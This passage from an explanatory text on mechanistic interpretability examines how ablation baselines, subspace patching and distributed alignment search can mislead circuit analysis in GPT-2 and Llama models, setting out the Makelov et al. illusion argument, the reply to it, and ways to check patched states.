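Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, using a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head, only to carry each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes the position information.

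Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. An earlier comparison of three search methods had defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, although the methods themselves replaced activations with values from other prompts. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the search, and adapted two of the methods to test connections instead of whole components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. They apply the same reasoning to IOI, recommending zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if that behaviour is taken as given.

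On this view, two scores for the same circuit measured against different baselines don't contradict each other, just as two contrastive explanations with different foils don't. A claim such as "these heads perform IOI" is incomplete without the prompts, the ablation and the metric.

Naming the baseline works well when the choice is between zeros and values from another prompt, but some other changes leave the question the same. A mean over seven prompts and a mean over a hundred estimate the same quantity, so a circuit's score shouldn't depend much on which is used. Two search methods given the same corrupted prompts are meant to find the same effects, yet their circuits overlapped less than those of different tasks. Naming the baseline doesn't resolve these disagreements, so they are better evidence that some circuit claims are unstable. Nor is every choice a matter of taste, since Miller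 and colleagues themselves say that a circuit described as a set of connections should be tested on connections.

Naming the contrast also makes a claim narrower. People want circuits partly to predict or change what a model will do on untested prompts, and the verb-agreement example shows how badly this can fail. Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts on which a model uses the same circuit. That would remove the mismatch between templates, but would also make it true by definition that one circuit performs the task. Researchers would still have to find out which prompts belong to the task, and Wu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do this yet.

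## Can a patch create a state the model never reaches by itself?

Random noise, zeros and repeated projection can all put a network into a state that no prompt produces. Copying an activation from a second ordinary prompt can also do this. The copied value has occurred in a real forward pass, but the patched run combines it with activations from a different one. Suppose two neurons are both 1 on plural sentences and both 0 on singular ones. Copying only the first neuron from a plural sentence into a singular one gives the pair (1, 0), which neither sentence produces.

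Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that it is hard to avoid creating such states when patching. If the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that every such mixture stays natural only if each value of one activation can occur with each value of the others, which is not true of neurons that always change together.

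Measuring a natural indirect effect usually requires a new combination of activations, so creating one isn't an error in itself. However, later layers may respond to it through a mechanism they don't use on ordinary prompts.

### Patching along one direction

The risk is greater when an experimenter patches only part of a component. Many researchers think that models represent a property as a direction in an activation rather than as a single neuron. Subspace patching therefore replaces an activation's value along one or more directions and leaves the rest alone. If a is the source activation, b is the activation it replaces in part, and v is a direction of length 1, then

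patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can mislead. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first tracks the property under study but doesn't affect the output. The second drives the output but is 0 on every prompt. The table shows the results of patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0).

| What the experimenter copies | Resulting activation | Output |
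|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The value along the direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the last patch changes the output. The direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71), and the two activations differ by 1.41 along it, so the patch adds (1, 1). The first number differs between the prompts, and patching along this direction transfers part of that difference to the second number, which can affect the output.

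A patch can put a model in a state it never reaches by itself and still look exactly like a successful intervention. Makelov and his co-authors describe a network that turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and then outputs twice the second number plus the third. Its output is always x. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 5, as if the input had been 5. But the third number, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. They call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch has the intended effect but produces it through a dormant pathway, here the second number, which is always 0 without the patch.

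### Name positions and facts

Makelov et al. looked for this in a real model using distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the intended output. The search is based only on the output, so it doesn't favor directions that the model normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for the signal that tells the name movers which name position to avoid in the IOI task. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, trying to make the model prefer the repeated name. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and, separately, the activations inside layer 8's MLP. Both locations lie between the S-inhibition heads, which send the signal, and the name movers, which use it. But Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution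 from this MLP.

An MLP's activations are useful for this test because part of them provably can't affect the model's output. A matrix maps this MLP's 3,072 activations to the 768 numbers that are added to the residual stream, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Any direction therefore splits into a part that the matrix maps to zero and a part that affects the matrix's output. In the table, a fall of 100% means that the patch removed the model's average preference for the right name, and a larger fall means that the patch reversed that preference.

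| What they patched | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

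In the MLP, the direction had a substantial effect, but most of it disappeared without the ignored part. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect. (Later components jointly read every direction of the residual stream, so for this test the researchers counted only what the name movers use to decide where to attend.)

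The test prompts used different names, objects, places and templates from the search prompts, so the direction wasn't merely fitted to particular examples. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their best evidence, since a random MLP has learned nothing about names.

They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its activations will usually reflect the signal, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. This argument is informal, and they tested only two tasks. Patching the residual stream is safer because everything that earlier layers add at the last token passes through it, so the signal cannot bypass the patch.

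The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, the researchers fitted a direction so that patching along it would make the model give the answer for the other fact, such as one landmark's city when the prompt named another landmark. This often changed the answer, but patching only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, or the whole MLP activation, had little effect.

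This may help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had found little. Makelov et al. show that any such patch has a matching ROME-style edit to the MLP's weights that produces the same output at the patched token. They also approximated actual ROME edits by interventions along one direction. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

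### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a genuine representation can have a large part with no effect on them.

Their example is the network with activations (x, 0, x). Everyone agrees that the third activation carries the signal. But the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to their calculation, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would fail the test.

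That calculation leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of about 0.45. If we scale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes, but so does the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). The output depends on only one combination of the three numbers, so all directions that affect it are the same up to scale once we remove the parts that don't affect it. This network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

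Their broader point is harder to dismiss, because the same activation can be described in two ways. In the two-number example, let p be the sum of the numbers and q the first minus the second. The output is (p − q)/2. On ordinary prompts p and q are equal, so both track the property and their effects on the output cancel. Patching along (1, 1) changes p and leaves q alone. On this description, the patch changes one of two active signals rather than activating a dormant one. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic equally well.

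Makelov et al. acknowledge that the labels are artificial in their three-number network, where a rotation can make the misleading direction the faithful one. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. They also find it implausible that MLPs throughout a model would contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly. The result with random weights supports them, because training can't have created such a pair in those weights.

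The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. Wu et al. regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a null result. They note that if a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half although the behaviour hardly changes. That is a fair criticism of the metric, but it doesn't apply to this experiment, where GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov et al. argue that this is a large effect for one component, since several components normally contribute to the behaviour.

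Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was specific to one pair of facts, and a direction that makes the model return one particular answer explains little. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) limit their claim to "naïve approaches" and say the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is a co-author of both that version and the reply.

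When Wu et al. repeated the IOI search, they flipped 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP, so both groups agree that this MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The main open question is whether a misleading direction can flip most answers on many new examples. The IOI direction worked on new prompts but flipped few answers. The factual directions flipped many answers, but each fitted only one pair.

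### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues examined three kinds of intervention in Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One adds the difference between two average activations, one substitutes a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and one is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. They measured how far the altered activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match those in another. For all three interventions, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this difference alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

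A departure from natural states doesn't undermine a claim about a layer's output if it has no effect on the rest of the network. It may still undermine a claim about individual neurons in that layer, because changes in their contributions can cancel out. It is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway that changes the conclusion. Grant et al. construct a network with three ReLU units that classifies an input as A if the units' sum is above 0 and as B otherwise. To change B to A, they add the average A activation minus the average B activation.

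| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B examples now count as A. In the first, the change works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural example. In the second, it works through unit 1, as it does for a natural A example. The two results look equally successful if we check only the answers.

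A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of this network, another input can push the answer towards a third class, C. After the patch on the first B example, the network answers C once that input exceeds 0.75, while without the patch the input has to exceed 1.25. Tests that use only small values of the input would miss this difference.

To address this, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS during training. They average natural activations with the property values the patch should produce, and penalise the patched activation for its distance from that average. In the two-number example, patching along (1, 1) produces (0, 1), which is 1.41 away from the natural target (1, 0), so the penalty would discourage this direction.

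A small penalty moved the patched activations in the 7-billion-parameter model closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial network, a version that used only the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions it found also transferred better to classes that the search had not used.

The researchers present this as a first step, since a hidden pathway may still be active when the distance is smaller. The average can also be a poor target, because an average of natural activations may not behave like a natural one. In the network with three ReLU units, averaging the two A examples leaves all three units inactive, so the network classifies the average as B.

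### Checking a patched state

Comparing patched activations with natural ones can reveal an unnatural state if the comparison covers whole combinations of values. In the pair of neurons from the beginning of this section, 0 and 1 are both ordinary values for each neuron, so checking each one separately would miss an unusual combination. The overall distance from natural activations may be large because of changes that later layers ignore, or small despite a change to one influential unit, so it also helps to look for units that become active only after the patch, as unit 3 does. Even an activation that looks natural may not fit the token where it is patched in if the rest of the prompt is different.

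Experimenters can also patch the full component, which avoids unnatural mixtures inside it. If only the subspace patch has an effect, as in layer 8's MLP, the results don't show that the component normally carries the property to the output. The pathway may be dormant, or two active signals may cancel. If both patches have an effect, the component matters, but the model may not use the chosen direction. Removing the part of the direction that later components ignore and patching again tests this more directly, but requires knowing what those components read.

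Control patches help test other explanations for a patch's effect. Patching between two prompts with the same property should have no effect. If it has one, the direction probably carries something else too. Patching random directions shows how easily any disturbance changes the answer, but this is a weak control for DAS, which searches for an effective direction. A fairer control is to run the same search on a component with random weights. If the search succeeds there, success in the real component is little evidence of what the model has learned, though the direction could still be genuine. Testing on new prompts rules out memorised examples but not dormant pathways, as the IOI experiment shows.

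A second baseline can show that a result depends on one particular starting state, but two baselines can share a fault. In the two-number example, patching along (1, 1) from (3, 0) instead of (1, 0) gives (1, 2), and using the average value along that direction gives (−0.5, 0.5). Both make the second number nonzero, so their agreement would only make the wrong conclusion seem better supported.

Finding the direction by a different method is more informative in such a case. Makelov et al. calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one from DAS, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the S-inhibition heads write to the DAS direction on ordinary prompts, which comparing patched outputs could not have shown.
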